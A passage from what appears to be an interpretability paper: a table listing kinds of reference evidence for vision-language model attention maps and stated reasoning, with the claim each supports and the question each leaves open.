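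| Reference | Claim it can validate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Object boxes | Attention falls on the object that the text names | Whether the text depends on that object |
| Expert masks | The map highlights evidence that an expert would accept | Whether the model used that evidence |
| Human gaze | The map resembles where people look during the same task | Whether the model used those places, or needed to |
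| Stated reasoning | The model's statements about the image are true, if someone checks them | Whether the answer depended on those statements |
| Interventions on the image, as in Wen and colleagues | The output depends on an object or region | Which heads used it, and when |
| Interventions on attention, as in Gandikota and Bau | Changing certain heads changes the text | Whether the model needs those heads in an ordinary run |
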